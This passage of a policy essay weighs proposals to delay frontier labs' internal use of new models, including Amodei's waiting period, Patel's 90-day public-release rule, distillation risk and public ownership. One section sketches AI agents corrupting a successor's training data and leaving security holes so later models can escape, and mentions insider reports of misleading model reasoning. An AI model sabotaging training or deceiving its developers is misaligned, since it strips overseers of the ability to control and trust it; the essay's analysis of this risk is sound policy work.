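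The proposal's main clause, which Lifland quotes, would bar a lab that trained a significantly more capable frontier model from using it to improve the abilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make that period much longer. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

A lab could sell the model during the wait, but would not have to. The rule might slightly encourage sales, since a lab gets less out of a new model while its researchers cannot use it to build the next one. Another of Amodei's proposals would let the government block both a model's release and its internal use, but nothing in his framework would require a lab to sell a model.

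Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the law would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the same group's forecasting model. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two, but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not.

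### Patel's 90 days in public

On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed amending Amodei's plan so that a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Patel thought this would help researchers find and fix alignment problems, show the public and governments what AI can do, keep one company from becoming too powerful, and reduce the pressure to race.

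A lab could still take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release. The public version could also be weaker in some fields. Patel suggested it might refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that other countries could not use it to improve their own models while American labs waited. In his example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been public.

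The dates for Mythos Preview show how much stricter Patel's rule would be. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic finished training the model around 24 February, when its staff began using an early version widely.

| Rule | Earliest use in building the next model |
|---|---|
| No legal waiting period | 24 February |
| Amodei's proposal, at 90 days | 25 May |
| Patel's proposal, counted from Fable 5's release on 9 June | 7 September |

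Fable 5 was also unavailable for more than two weeks in June because of the government's export order. Patel's rule would need to specify whether the 90 days keep running when officials take a model off the market.

The rule would allow what Kantrowitz described. A lab could make its new model public through ChatGPT or Claude Code, keep it out of the API, and start using it for research 90 days later. To protect companies that build on labs' models, the law would have to define public release to include API access.

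### Why Patel expects the gap to grow

Kantrowitz thought labs would keep their best models to make better products. Patel thinks they will keep them to do AI research, and that their reasons for doing so will become stronger. As progress speeds up, a delay of the same length will leave the public further behind. Releasing a model also slows down a lab that is trying to reach superintelligence first, because the lab has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and train the model for tasks that contribute nothing to AI research, such as making slides.

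Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI may be able to do some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If every new model then threatens another group of workers, labs may keep their models private to avoid the public reaction.

The benefits of release would shrink relative to what a lab could earn by reaching superintelligence first. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage that draws on a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to estimates in the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of its computing capacity goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

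OpenAI has publicly described the value of having a model first. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reported that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said Astra was probably OpenAI's "biggest competitive advantage" before general release. He said the model had made the team so productive that it brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

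These figures support Patel's claim that internal use is becoming more valuable, but OpenAI still released Astra within weeks. Labs also need money for the computers their research requires, and Anthropic could hardly meet its spending commitments without customers unless investors paid instead. Patel's prediction is therefore more convincing for a time when AI research is much more automated than it was in late 2026.

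### Is a model unsafe for the public also unsafe for research?

Patel argues that a lab should not use a model to build its successor if the lab does not trust the model with the public. Patel compares this to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park. If the lab's monitoring cannot catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, it may also miss a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model. Those agents could leave security holes that help later, more capable models escape.

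This argument is strong for models that might act against their developers, and it fits insiders' reports to Mills of misleading reasoning. It is weaker for misuse by outsiders. A model could follow instructions faithfully and still be dangerous to release, because some members of the public would ask it for help with an attack and could try thousands of times to get around its safeguards. A lab has fewer researchers and can check who they are and what they do. Stopping determined attackers is therefore partly a separate problem from keeping a research model under control.

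Patel would let labs solve that problem before release, but his rule would also bar them from using their best model for research until 90 days after release. That would give them a strong reason to declare the safeguards good enough too soon. Outside testing of the safeguards could reduce this danger, and Amodei wants to make such testing compulsory.

Another objection is distillation. At the rate Anthropic alleged in its complaint about operators linked to Alibaba, copiers could collect 57.6 million exchanges with a model in 90 days, before the lab could use the model to build a better one. Even if the model refused to help with AI research, they could still copy its skill at coding or mathematics.

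An American law might also leave foreign labs free to use their new models immediately. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). A 90-day wait equals a quarter to half of that lead, though American labs would lose less than that because their research would continue with older models.

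AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubted that a trouble-free public period would prove much about whether a model is safe to use for AI research. Patel's own exception adds to this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, the 90 days will not show how the model behaves when it does that work.

### Who would hold the power?

Patel fears that withholding would give the leading AI company too much power. It could use the withheld model to improve its products, speed up its research and widen its lead, while everyone else had something weaker. In an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), he and the analyst Dylan Patel discussed how Anthropic and OpenAI could outbid others for computers because the two labs earn more from them. The two speakers could not settle whether anything would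 counteract this, given the advantages of scale and the prospect of self-improving AI.

Slowing down might also protect the companies already in front. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics made this argument after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

People who oppose release worry more about what people outside the labs could do with the models than about what the labs could do. A powerful cyberattack tool is dangerous whether one company has it or thousands of customers do. Some insiders described to Mills an arrangement in which labs would offer the models only through their own products, which would limit misuse but leave the labs in control.

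Releasing a model would transfer less power than this dispute suggests, because the lab would keep the weights and could still cut customers off. If public models refused to help with advanced AI research, as Patel suggested, competing labs could not use them to catch up. His rule would spread the economic benefits of AI more than the ability to build it. But it would also delay the lab's own use of the model, which would directly limit how fast the lab could pull ahead. Amodei's waiting period would do the same without exposing the model to outsiders, though the lab could still use the model for everything except building better AI.

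### Public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the government take over the two labs if they fail in the financial markets. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres, under strict rules on what they could charge.

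Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more open and to serve the public instead of shareholders. A public lab would have no commercial reason to withhold its best model from companies that compete with its products. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though Schneier and Sanders do not claim that these labs match OpenAI or Anthropic.

The condition for a takeover had not been met by early December. Anthropic's shares traded at almost $99 on 30 November, according to Parekh, above their public offering price of $83 earlier that month. Some readers of Schneier's blog did not trust the US government to run the labs for the public good.

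Public ownership would remove the profit motive for withholding a model, but not other motives. Officials could keep a powerful model for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, or refuse to release it because they considered it dangerous. The government had already cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without owning any part of Anthropic. A publicly owned lab would still need rules about who may use its best model, and outsiders would need a way to check that officials followed them.
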